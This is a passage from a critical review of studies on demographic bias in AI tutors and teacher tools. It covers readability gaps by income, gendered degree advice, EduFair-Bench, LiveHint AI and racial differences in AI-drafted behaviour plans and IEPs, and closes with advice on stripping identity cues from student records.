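Because a real student record contains more than one label, Gupta and colleagues wrote 100 profiles of Indian students and 100 of American ones, each combining income, disability, gender, type of college and location with details specific to the country, such as caste or race. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B) explained 21 maths problems to every student, plus 50 questions from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The models also did a version of the choosing task. The table shows the main effects on text difficulty as Cohen's *d*.

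| Detail in the profile | Students who got more complex text | Effect size | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | High-income | 0.21 to 0.81 | None, all four models did this |
| College | Elite colleges | 0.17 to 0.46 | Some comparisons not significant |
| Disability | Able-bodied | Up to 0.38 | GPT-OSS 20B did the reverse |
| Location | Urban | 0.10 to 0.32 | Weaker for American students |
| Language of schooling (India only) | Schooled in English | 0.14 to 0.26 | Not significant for GPT-4o |
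| Caste, race, gender | Mostly no significant difference | – | GPT-4o wrote more simply for one Hispanic category than for White students (0.31) |

Qwen produced the 0.81 for income in the choosing task, when the prompt told the model to *be* the student. In the writing task, the largest income effect for Indian students in maths was 0.42, from GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the exam questions averaged grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones.

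The paper calls the language of schooling the largest single effect in India, but by Cohen's *d* it is smaller (0.26) than the effect of income. The paper also cites the finding that English-schooled students received all of the most complex tenth of the maths explanations. Both results can't describe individual explanations, because a *d* of 0.26 with two groups of equal size would give English-schooled students only about 60% of the top tenth. The 100% presumably refers to averages over many explanations. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so even a modest difference can separate the groups completely.

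Gupta and colleagues also suggest that caste acts indirectly, through income and college. That may well be true in Indian society, but it can't explain much here, because the profiles state income and college separately. The simpler interpretation is that these models' responses depended on signs of money and schooling, and little on the official caste category.

### How disadvantages combine

Suppose a low-income label lowers the level of an explanation by 0.4 grades and a disability label lowers it by 0.6. If a student with both labels gets text 1.0 grade simpler, the effects add up, and a tester could have predicted the result from two single-label tests. If the text is 1.5 grades simpler, the labels amplify each other, which only a test of both labels together will reveal.

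Gupta and colleagues conclude that disadvantages amplify each other, with a gap of up to 2.55 grade levels between the most and least privileged profiles. The gap is large, but their evidence for amplification is weaker than their evidence for addition:

- **College and income.** High-income students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) got text 1.15 grades more complex than low-income students at state colleges, with a *d* of 0.47. GPT-4o-mini's separate effects on the same exam questions were 0.21 for income and 0.17 for college, which add up to 0.38. If the combined figure comes from the same model, as the grade levels suggest, the excess over simple addition is small.
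- **Growing variation.** When the researchers added details to the profiles one at a time, the variance in grade level rose from 3.77 to 5.31. But simple addition also predicts this, since every detail that matters gives the explanations another reason to differ.
- **Disability within castes.** The disability penalty was 0.74 grades for students in the General category, 0.68 for Other Backward Classes, 0.54 for Scheduled Castes and 1.06 for Scheduled Tribes. If disadvantages amplified each other, students in the General category, the most privileged, should have had the smallest penalty.

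Even if the effects of separate disadvantages only add up, a student with several of them is badly served. Attending an elite college doesn't cancel the effects of other disadvantages. Among IIT students, all of whom had presumably passed the same very hard exam, disabled students got text 0.68 grades simpler than non-disabled students did, and those schooled in Hindi or a regional language got text about 2.6 grades simpler than those schooled in English. The language gap is larger than the headline gap of 2.55 grades, but with 100 profiles spread over four types of college, it probably depends on about a dozen students in each language group.

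### Is simpler prose worse teaching?

These gaps are all in readability, and it isn't obvious which students they disadvantage. If sentence length were the only difference, an income gap of 0.43 grades would mean sentences of about 16.4 words instead of 15, which wouldn't harm anyone's education. A gap of 2.55 grades would mean about 24 words instead of 15, which a reader would notice and might dislike. Plain prose is often easier to learn from, so the high-income student could be getting the worse explanation.

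Gupta and colleagues say they make no claim about which level teaches best, but they also describe the simpler explanations as a disadvantage. The pair of circuit explanations described earlier is better evidence of a disadvantage than the averages are. Qwen began the explanation for the well-off student with "we can assume a solid understanding of basic physics concepts". The other explanation included a promise to use simple language and defined a lamp and a capacitor. Both were limited to 512 tokens. The first got to the phase angle, which the question asked for, but the second reached the limit before getting there.

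Going without the answer is a real loss, though the length limit helped to cause it and the readability scores don't reflect it.

Under the rule for sorting differences, adapting to income fails the first check whether the text becomes simpler or more complex, because income isn't something the student has shown or a need she has stated. Language of schooling is a harder case. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a student schooled in Hindi may welcome simpler English, but the model doesn't know that she needs it. Researchers have mostly not measured whether these explanations also fail the second check, which is whether students get equally useful help. A tester could score whether each explanation is correct, includes the necessary steps, answers the question and leaves the student something to try. Explanations at grade 8 and grade 13 levels could both pass.

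### Advice about what to study

A list of recommended degrees is easier to judge, because a subject is either on it or not. In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked 11 commercial models in Italian to recommend five degrees to an undecided student. They changed only the endings that mark gender, as in *indeciso* or *indecisa* for "undecided". Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics in both cases. It added medicine, communication and biotechnology for the masculine version, and nursing, linguistic mediation and psychology for the feminine one.

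To measure the shift, the researchers gave a science or technology degree 5 points in first place, 4 in second and so on, so a list of only such degrees scored 15. They calculated how many points, on average, the scores for one gender would have to move to match those for the other. The gap was 1.20 points when only word endings indicated gender and 1.73 when the prompt also contained a typical male or female name, so about 69% of the bias was present without a name. The share was 61% and 76% on the study's two other measures, which compare the whole mix of subjects.

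The size of the gap depends heavily on how the request begins. It was 0.50 for "I am a student", 0.57 for "My son" or "My daughter" and 2.62 for "You are a student". The average of the three is close to the overall 1.20, so most of the overall gap comes from prompts that give the model the role of a student, which no real student would write. For a real student, the shift away from science is small, at half a point out of 15, but the mix of subjects still changed in the first-person prompts. Students who used a gender-neutral ending, such as an asterisk, got nearly the same mix as those who used the feminine one.

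Benedetto and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that developers have suppressed the bias in ordinary requests without removing the underlying associations. Their interpretation fits the results and supports leaving demographic labels out of prompts for simulated students.

Newer models were not reliably less biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was less biased than two Gemini 1.5 models, but Claude 4 Sonnet was no less biased than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the OpenAI models, was among the least biased in its mix of subjects. Smaller models were generally more biased than larger ones from the same company, so a tutoring company that uses a small model to save money may get more biased output.

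None of these students mentioned a favourite subject or any marks, so the models had little to go on but gender. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps. The researchers had six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek's version 3.2 models, play an experienced school counsellor in ten situations, such as planning for graduation or placing a student in a course. The prompts described the student either as "a student" or as one of 14 kinds, such as "a low-income student" or "an Asian female student". They gave nine levels of detail, from the label alone to a record with average marks and attendance. The models answered with a single letter, which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 4. With ten versions of each description and three questions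 per situation, this produced 243,000 answers.

Of 756 comparisons with the unlabelled student, 111 (14.7%) were statistically significant after correction. The differences were clearest for social class. Given only the label, the models rated a low-income student's future after graduation 0.59 points below that of "a student", and an affluent student's 0.39 points above. The 0.98-point gap between the two is nearly a third of the distance between "service industry" and "professional career". Asian students got more ambitious college advice than the unlabelled student. So did African American girls, although human teachers tend to underestimate Black students.

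A model given only a student's income has to rely on assumptions, so these results measure those assumptions. The gaps shrank when the models had more specific information. The average difference, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. For social class labels, it fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 once average marks and attendance were added. A student with average marks can be rated higher or lower, so the gap didn't shrink simply because the models gave everyone the top score.

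The models also differed. For GPT-5.2, 13 of the 14 labels had no significant overall effect. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor students. DeepSeek Reasoner rated labelled students well above the unlabelled one even when it was given their marks, but White students benefited too, so this looks more like leniency towards any labelled student than favouritism towards one race. When the description of the student was vague and negative, most models similarly rated nearly every labelled group higher than "a student". This is another reason to compare groups with each other and not only with an unlabelled student.

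Detailed information about a student may not be enough to make a tutor fair. Adamczyk and colleagues recommend building systems that collect detailed, objective facts, and their results support this for one-letter judgements about a student's prospects. But in Tan and colleagues' experiment on essay feedback, each model received the whole essay, and the labels still changed the comments. Those models were older, and an essay requires more interpretation than a grade average. Until someone repeats the feedback test with newer models, we can't assume that the "English learner" field won't affect the feedback on Lucía's paragraph.

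### Stereotypes in stories, word problems and lessons

AI tutors also make up characters, and students may notice who they are. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories in 2023 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. For one set, they prompted the models to write about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student" in one of 15 school subjects. They gave no names, so the models chose them.

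| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 52 | 21 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |

The set contains 75,000 stories, 1,000 per subject from each model. Maria struggles in about 18% of them and is the star in less than 0.5%. In one story, John helps Maria with Spanish, her first language. Priya and Amari (a name the researchers associate mostly with Black Americans) are the exceptions, but all their star roles came from PaLM 2.

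Shieh and colleagues also report that characters from some groups were hundreds or thousands of times more likely to struggle than to excel. The largest ratios are less informative than the counts because they divide by a number close to zero. The study lists stereotype threat among the harms, but the evidence for its effect on test scores has since weakened. A Latina student who repeatedly reads about characters named Maria who need help may still draw conclusions about students like her. In the Stanford HAI interview *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024), Vassel describes a different problem with Native Americans, who rarely appeared as students. When they did appear in the stories, it was usually as a subject for others to study.

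Gender bias takes a different form in later models. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. A test that looks only for too few women would miss this pattern. The amount of detail in the prompt also matters. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reports that five models wrote children's stories with less gender bias when the prompt gave the character stereotyped traits than when it was neutral, although combining several male traits could make the bias worse.

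Maths teachers can ask a model to adapt word problems to their students' culture. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 60 English problems into seven languages and adapt them for students in India, Pakistan and Italy. The prompt named the country, but the models used Bangladesh's currency in 77 of the 101 mentions of money in problems for Bengali-speaking students in India. For students in Pakistan, they turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition at Eid, which isn't an Eid tradition.

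A teacher who knows the culture could catch both mistakes by reading the problem. The loss of variety is harder to see, because every name in a set of problems can be plausible and local even if the same few keep recurring. In all 21 combinations of language and model, the adapted problems drew on a narrower range of names, foods, places and other details than the originals. Averaged over all kinds of detail, the loss was modest, about 0.2 bits of entropy (a measure of variety). For people's names it was 2.64 bits, which is like cutting the number of equally common names to about a sixth. This is probably because the model adapted one problem at a time and chose a typical name for each, without access to the names it had already used.

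Such patterns appear only across many texts, so a publisher might want software to find them. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, tried this on AI-generated lessons for training tutors. GPT-4o picks out the words for groups, such as women and men or Mexicans and Germans, and the words for the qualities the lesson attributes to them. An association test then uses the words' embeddings to measure how much more closely one group is tied to certain qualities than another group is. On four lessons, the scores correlated almost perfectly with scores from human-made word lists (*r* = 0.993).

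Four lessons are too few to establish that the method works, and agreement about the score doesn't show that it detects stereotypes. The paper doesn't report gender separately, so readers can't tell how strongly these lessons associate women or men with particular qualities. When a lesson mentions several groups, the method averages the scores for every pair of groups. Each score can be positive or negative depending on which group comes first, so strong associations can cancel out. Only one of the four lessons showed even a small effect. An editor would find the word list for a lesson called "Profiles of Student Success" more useful than the score, because the list links Americans with creativity and leadership, the Chinese with precision and discipline, and Germans with vocational training.

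### The same tutor in another language

A student who writes to the tutor in another language may get a worse tutor, with no label or stereotype involved. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, compared six models in English and six other languages. In the tutoring task, the model had to lead a student with a wrong solution to the right answer without giving it away. A weaker model played the student, and there were 200 problems per language. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates, how often the student reached the answer and how often this happened without the tutor revealing it. GPT-4o's results were:

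| Language | Student reached the answer | Tutor gave it away | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0% | 2.5% | 94.7% |
| Arabic | 94.5% | 5.9% | 91.4% |
| Ukrainian | 93.0% | 3.5% | 91.2% |
| Hindi | 95.0% | 8.5% | 90.5% |
| Farsi | 89.0% | 6.5% | 85.6% |
| Telugu | 77.5% | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Czech | 65.5% | 32.5% | 43.8% |

GPT-4o failed in Czech and Telugu because it didn't hold back the answer and guide the student to it. It could still identify the students' mistakes. When it had to pick the misconception behind a wrong answer from four options, it was right 97.6% of the time in English, 96.9% in Czech and 95.2% in Telugu, even though the questions were machine-translated. The researchers also found the Czech conversations distracting because they kept switching between formal and informal address.

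The simulated student also had to work in Czech and Telugu, and may have caused some of the failures itself. But every tutor worked with the same student, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away the answer in only 2.5% of Czech conversations and 4% of Telugu ones. Gemini's scores still fell, to 70.2% in Czech and 58.9% in Telugu, because the student reached the answer less often.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. But strong results in English were a poor guide to performance in Czech. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash in English, 94.7% against 93.0%. A school that chose GPT-4o for that reason would have got a tutor that gave Czech-speaking students the answer in about a third of conversations.

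## What tests of whole conversations and real products have found

Testing whole conversations revealed GPT-4o's tendency to give away answers in Czech. A tutor can also treat two students who write in the same language differently if it has different information about them. Over ten turns, Emily might keep getting questions while Lucía gets hints that complete half of each step for her, and no single reply would look wrong. *EduFair-Bench*, by Zhao and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, looked for such differences.

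### Five tutors and one simulated student

The test bank holds 907 multi-step maths problems, plus 500 physics and 500 chemistry questions from a multiple-choice science collection. Some of the science questions can be answered with just a term, such as "supercritical fluid" for matter with properties between those of a gas and a liquid.

Five models acted as tutors: GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, which has extra training in reasoning, and TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in tutoring. All date from 2025 or earlier. Their instructions were to guide the student to the answer without giving it away. One sentence described the student, for example "This is a Grade 9 immigrant student taking a mathematics class." It came in nine versions:

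- female or male;
- native-born or immigrant;
- first language English or another language;
- from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family.

The tutor then talked to the simulated student for up to ten turns. There was one conversation for each combination of tutor, question and description, about 74,000 in total. An LLM judge scored every tutor turn on the five behaviours described earlier: recognising the student's mistake, giving away the answer, asking a smaller question, leaving the student something to do, and softening corrections. In two smaller experiments, the tutor was given only a name, or was told a gender that conflicted with the student's own.

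The table shows the average size of the gaps, |*r*|, across the five behaviours and four kinds of identity. The last two rows show the least that chance alone would produce, calculated with the formula derived earlier. GPT-5-mini has its own row because it did only about 30% of the questions.

| Tutor | Maths | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.094 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
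| TutorRL-7B | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.162 |
| Chance alone, first four tutors | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Chance alone, GPT-5-mini | 0.056 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Zhao and colleagues tested five models, which is too few to show whether a tutor's capability is related to its fairness. They conclude that the two have little to do with each other, because the "smallest" model, Llama, was the most even and the four "more capable" ones all had wide gaps. But two of those four have 7 billion parameters, fewer than Llama's 8 billion. Llama also played the student, so as a tutor it was teaching a copy of itself. GPT-5-mini's position in the ranking depends on how much of its average comes from the smaller sample.

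### Which gaps are larger than chance

In maths, the widest gaps were mostly in asking smaller questions (up to 0.144), leaving the student something to do (up to 0.169) and recognising mistakes (up to 0.165). Gaps in the tone of corrections stayed below 0.08. In the sciences, tone was one of the most uneven behaviours, with average gaps of 0.102 to 0.168 in chemistry and 0.129 to 0.294 in physics.

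Ties make the results for tone hard to interpret. The judge scores tone only when the student has just made a mistake, and a tutor that always says "not quite" and never "wrong" gets a perfect score with both groups. Many pairs of conversations will then tie, which raises the gap expected by chance. If only 60 of the 500 chemistry pairs differed in tone, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.10 to 0.12, and some of the published gaps are no larger than that. The published results don't include the number of ties.

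Comparing gaps across identities gives a rough check on whether ties explain them. In physics, DeepSeek's average gap was 0.281 for first language and 0.216 for immigration, but only 0.032 for gender, with the same tutor, questions and judge. If ties had raised the chance level to 0.2, the gender gap would probably be near 0.2 as well, so DeepSeek's physics tutoring almost certainly did depend on the student's stated language and origin. Word counts, which need no judge, support this. The ratio of the tutor's words to the student's also varied far more with identity for DeepSeek in physics (0.222) than for any other tutor in any subject.

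GPT-5-mini passes the same check in physics, where its gap was 0.066 for immigration, about the chance level, and between 0.184 and 0.206 for gender, income and first language. In maths its four averages ranged from 0.048 to 0.080, around a chance level of at least 0.056. A school that wanted GPT-5-mini only as a maths tutor would have no good evidence of bias from this test. (It would have no good evidence of fairness either, because 272 problems can miss a modest gap.)

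The paper's main finding about identity, that first language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and income, depends mostly on one model, DeepSeek. Averaged over all tutors and subjects, the gap is 0.120 for first language, 0.102 for income, 0.097 for immigration and 0.084 for gender, so income has a larger gap than immigration even with DeepSeek included. Without DeepSeek, the gap is 0.106 for both first language and income, 0.098 for gender and 0.081 for immigration.

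### Gaps without a direction

A tutor with a stable bias against some group should show it in more than one subject. The published results cover 100 combinations of tutor, kind of identity and teaching behaviour, and in 24 of them the gap has the same sign in maths, chemistry and physics. If the signs were random, about 25 would match. For first language, which had the largest gaps, the signs agree in only 3 of 25 combinations.

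Some of the reversals are large. Qwen's gender gap in the tone of corrections was +0.248 in chemistry and −0.512 in physics, so it was gentler with one sex in chemistry and with the other in physics. The questions for both subjects came from the same collection and were sorted by an automatic classifier, and it is hard to think of a stereotype that would reverse between the two. The gaps may not all be noise, because a real effect could be specific to a set of questions, but the reversals make them weaker evidence that these tutors treat girls, immigrants or English learners worse in general.

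DeepSeek again shows the effect most likely to be stable. Its gap by first language in recognising mistakes was −0.115 in maths, −0.208 in chemistry and −0.632 in physics. The physics gap is the largest in the study and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 300 comparisons, as long as about 50 of the 500 pairs differed. Recognising mistakes is also probably the behaviour that matters most, since a student whose tutor overlooks a mistake will build on it.

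However, Zhao and colleagues don't state which group a minus sign favours, so readers can't tell whether the tutor overlooked more mistakes by English learners or by native speakers. They also report no percentages, which a school would need because an *r* of −0.632 could mean that the tutor missed one more mistake in every five conversations or one more in fifty.

### Names, and a tutor with the wrong gender

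When the tutor received only a name, Llama was no longer the most even model. Its average gap in physics was 0.141 between names that differed in gender, 0.173 for ethnicity and 0.205 for both, compared with 0.067 when the prompt stated identity outright. Zhao and colleagues might have expected the opposite based on Tan and colleagues' essays, where names had less effect than labels.

But in chemistry, with the same four names and the same tutor, the gaps were only 0.033 to 0.073, close to what chance would produce. Across all tutors, the average gap between names was about 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in the other two subjects. The physics results still support the conclusion that names alone can change tutoring, at least for these four names.

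In the last experiment, the researchers set the student's gender separately from what they told the tutor about it. For example, they might tell the student model "You are female" but describe a male student in the tutor's prompt. The gender gap was larger when the two conflicted in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. For Qwen in maths, it rose from 0.073 to 0.238. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the tutor's handling of identity is a major source of bias, and that contradictory signals amplify it.

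Neither conclusion follows, as a small invented example shows. Suppose that describing the student as female to the *student* model raises some score by 3 points, and describing the student as female to the *tutor* lowers it by 2:

| Student's own gender | Gender in the tutor's prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Female | +1 |
| Male | Male | 0 |
| Female | Male | +3 |
| Male | Female | −2 |

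The gap is 1 point between the two matching conversations and 5 points between the two conflicting ones. The conflict itself has no effect in this example. The gaps differ because the tutor's and student's effects partly cancel when the genders match and add up when they don't. Swapping the effects, so that the tutor's information is worth +3 and the student's −2, gives gaps of the same size. A larger gap under conflict therefore can't show whether the tutor or the simulated student caused it.

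With the four versions of each conversation, the researchers could change only the tutor's information or only the student's gender, and report each gap separately. The published results give only the matching and conflicting gaps.

### Does training for good teaching reduce bias?

TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tutoring and was rewarded for doing it well. Comparing the two models should show how this training affects bias. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training "redistributes rather than removes" bias.

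The gap fell in nine of the 15 combinations of behaviour and subject and rose in the other six, and the overall average fell from 0.113 to 0.095. In physics, the gap in tone fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in recognising mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. The gaps for income and immigration shrank in every subject, but the gap for first language grew in all three, for example from 0.069 to 0.144 in maths.

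These figures are better described as showing slightly less bias on average but more bias for first language. They come from only one pair of models, and some of the changes are small enough to be chance. Still, they give a developer a reason to repeat a bias test after retraining a tutor, and to keep the results for each kind of identity separate, because the average alone would not have shown the increase for first language.

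It also shows that bias and teaching quality need separate tests. A tutor trained to ask better questions may still ask some students more questions than others, unless its rewards depend on asking everyone the same number.

### LiveHint AI, tested as a product

The five tutors in *EduFair-Bench* were models with a short prompt. A commercial tutor also has longer instructions, course material and filters, which might weaken or strengthen a model's reaction to identity. LiveHint AI, a maths tutor from the US company Carnegie Learning, receives the problem a student is working on and the vocabulary of the company's textbooks. In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested LiveHint AI with different underlying models. Carnegie Learning took part in the audit with researchers at Cornell, Columbia and the University of Michigan.

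Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering describes the design in *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025), written as a guest post for Digital Promise. The researchers took a simulated student's baseline message and changed one feature of it, by adding a statement such as "I am Spanish", changing the dialect from American to Indian English, or putting in typos and slang. The cues were therefore in the student's own messages, where a real tutor would usually find them, rather than in a sentence from a database.

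Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was more likely than the other underlying models to switch to another language, for example replying in Spanish when the student mentioned Spain. It was also more likely to use simpler language and add explanations when the message contained typos or slang. The post gives no rates, so a buyer can't tell whether these behaviors appeared in most conversations or in a few.

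Both reactions are understandable, but both fail the first check in the rule for sorting differences, because "I am Spanish" states a nationality and doesn't ask for anything. Some students would be glad of a reply in Spanish, but others are preparing for a test in English. The post suggests letting students choose the language, so that the tutor acts on a stated need instead of a guess.

Typos are a harder case because they are in the student's own writing, so a tutor can mistake evidence about her typing for evidence about her maths. A student who writes "wait y do i flip the sign" has asked a good question about inequalities, and a tutor that answers in simpler language is judging her maths by her spelling. If the tutor also explains more, the extra explanation might make a difficult step clear or do the step for her, and a word count can't show which.

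Three members of the same team, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), sent questions in several English dialects to Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, for *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in the dialects of marginalised groups, and typos made the problem worse. A tester who varies dialect and typos one at a time, as the LiveHint post describes, would miss this combined effect. Students who write in a minority dialect also make typos, so the combination is worth testing.

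The audit's main lesson for buyers is that they can't tell from a tutor's name which models and instructions it uses. The LiveHint post explains that Carnegie Learning can use a different model for each small part of the system. Test results therefore apply to a particular combination of models and instructions. The company says it continues to check new models, but a school that reads last year's audit should still ask whether the tutor uses the same models.

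Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Google's Gemini for schools points out that students can switch from Guided Learning mode to the ordinary chatbot whenever they like. A bias test of the guided mode alone would therefore cover only part of the help they get.

### Behaviour plans for Annie and Lakeesha

The test of real products that got the most attention covered AI assistants for teachers, not tutors. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) published an assessment of four such assistants, from Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool, and rated the whole category a "moderate risk". According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the evidence of racial bias came from two tools that suggest how to deal with a student's behaviour, one from Google and one from MagicSchool. The researchers described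 a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, then ran the same description 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans, half of them male and half female.

Overall, the plans were more punitive for students with Black-coded names and more supportive for students with white-coded names. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours, but didn't mention positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

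Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Chalkbeat that the pattern was visible only across a large sample, and that companies should consider withdrawing such tools until they improve them. Education Week (2025) reports that these differences concerned Torney more than the obviously stereotyped lessons the assessment found, because teachers can easily miss the differences.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the result. Google still switched off the Google Classroom shortcut for behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool, whose website promoted its assistant as "an unbiased tool", said that it tells users not to enter students' names and that it was working with Common Sense Media on detecting bias.

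Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, partly because the companies' replies don't describe what they tried. An honest attempt to repeat the test with a few dozen plans could easily find no difference, even if the original finding was correct. If about half of all plans include some feature, such as positive reinforcement, a tester with 50 plans per group has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 28 percentage points, and a much smaller chance of detecting a gap of 10. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the tester needs about 390 plans per group. But the original finding could also be wrong if the people who judged the plans knew the names.

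For anyone else to repeat the test, Common Sense Media would have needed to publish:

- the exact description of the student, every name, and how many plans each name got;
- the date and, where the company discloses it, the version of the model;
- a definition of "punitive" and "supportive" precise enough for two strangers to agree on, such as whether the plan mentions rewards, removal from class or contact with parents;
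- the counts for each group, from readers who couldn't see the names;
- all 100 plans.

The last item matters most because companies change their models and can switch a feature off, as Google did, and then nobody can run the test again. If the plans are public, a sceptic can still check the findings by masking the names and counting.

### A test with counts

An appendix to *Autoscoring Anticlimax* comes closer to this standard. It analyses 69 individualised education programmes (IEPs, the US support plans mentioned earlier) for a hypothetical student with difficulties in maths and behaviour, all from Khan Academy's tool for drafting them. The test varied the student's race and counted what the plans recommended. This is a selection:

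| Recommendation | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23) | White (21) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% | 0.001 |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% | 0.003 |
| Games or other play in maths lessons | 48% | 35% | 76% | 0.017 |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% | <0.001 |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% | <0.001 |
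| Regular behaviour check-ins | 40% | 39% | 29% | 0.7 |

The White student was much more likely to get a teacher's time, and the Black student was more likely to get timers and routines. A Bonferroni correction for the 16 recommendations that varied in frequency sets the significance threshold at about 0.003. The differences in teacher's time, routines and timers meet that threshold, and the difference in tutoring is borderline. These differences were large enough to detect with only 69 plans.

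The result mostly fits the pattern that Common Sense Media reported, but all 69 plans recommended reinforcing positive behaviour, which was one of the things missing from Kareem's plan. The prompts in the appendix were deliberately poor, and most of the plans contained material that doesn't belong in an IEP, such as training for school staff. A careful teacher would write a better prompt and might get a smaller difference. If the list of recommendations came from reading the same plans, the *p*-values also overstate the evidence, for the same reason as with Tan and colleagues' word lists.

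None of this measures how Khanmigo, MagicSchool or Gemini teach a student. A tutor responds to what the student has just written and can correct itself in its next reply, while a teacher tool may know the student only from a few lines an adult typed. The teacher tool's output goes to someone with the training and authority to change it. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for IEPs or behaviour plans at all, because these documents should draw on many sources gathered over a long time.

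On the other hand, a plan can affect a student for much longer than a single reply can, and the student may never see it. It can also become part of the tutor's input. Lucía's record, which the tutor is given before every reply, contains a note from her teacher that she "needs a lot of encouragement". If a teacher tool had drafted that note partly on the basis of her name, the tutor's input would contain the tool's stereotype, worded as her teacher's judgement. A test that changed only the name in the tutor's prompt would miss this stereotype, because the note would be the same in both versions.

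## Removing signs of identity from the prompt

The teacher's note can affect Lucía's tutoring only because the software sends it to the model. The simplest countermeasure is to send less information about the student, so the tutor has as little as possible to base a stereotype on.

### Cleaning a student record

A developer can do this in four steps:

1. List every field that reaches the model. The surest way is to save some complete requests and read them, because the software may add things that nobody thinks of as student data, such as a file name, an email address or a class called "ESL 8B".
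2. Drop names and group labels, or replace them. If the tutor should greet students by name, the model can write a placeholder that the software fills in afterwards.
3. Limit stored memory to what the student has learned and what help she has asked for, and delete remarks from unrelated chats.
4. Replace labels with evidence of learning. "Confuses area and perimeter" gives a tutor something to teach, while "low achieving" mostly gives it something to assume.

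Lucía's record might change like this:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Lucía | (placeholder) |
| Grade | 8 | 8 |
| Recent marks | C, C+, D | Gave an opinion without a reason in her last two letters (November 3 and 17) |
| School label | English learner: yes | Asked for definitions of academic words (October) |
| Teacher's note | "Needs a lot of encouragement" | Revised more after two comments than after six (November) |
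| Stored memory | Listens to a Spanish-language radio show with her grandmother | (deleted) |
| Message | Her paragraph and "is this good?" | Unchanged |

Each new line passes the first check in the rule for sorting differences, because it refers to her work or to something she asked for. The first line also points the tutor to what it overlooked. The dates matter because a tutor that keeps correcting a mistake Lucía stopped making in September is still treating her according to a label. Someone also has to check the evidence, because a biased marker can produce a biased list of mistakes.

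### What removal achieves

Removing labels probably removes the largest known cause of biased essay feedback. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, labels changed the wording of the feedback far more than names or the students' real characteristics did.

Labels can also make answers less accurate. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions after reading a short biography of the user. When the biography described someone with weak English or little education, all three models gave fewer correct answers and were more likely to be patronising.

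Names are also worth removing, although they had a smaller effect on feedback. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) reports that language models infer gender from academics' names about as well as standard software, which agreed with a human coder 97.4% of the time. A tutor given a student's first name can therefore usually infer the student's gender.

Removing signs of identity only helps where a developer controls the input. A student who uses an ordinary chatbot supplies those signs herself, and can only switch off its memory and leave out personal details. Removal also doesn't improve the tutor's default feedback, which may already lean towards corrections.

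### What the writing still gives away

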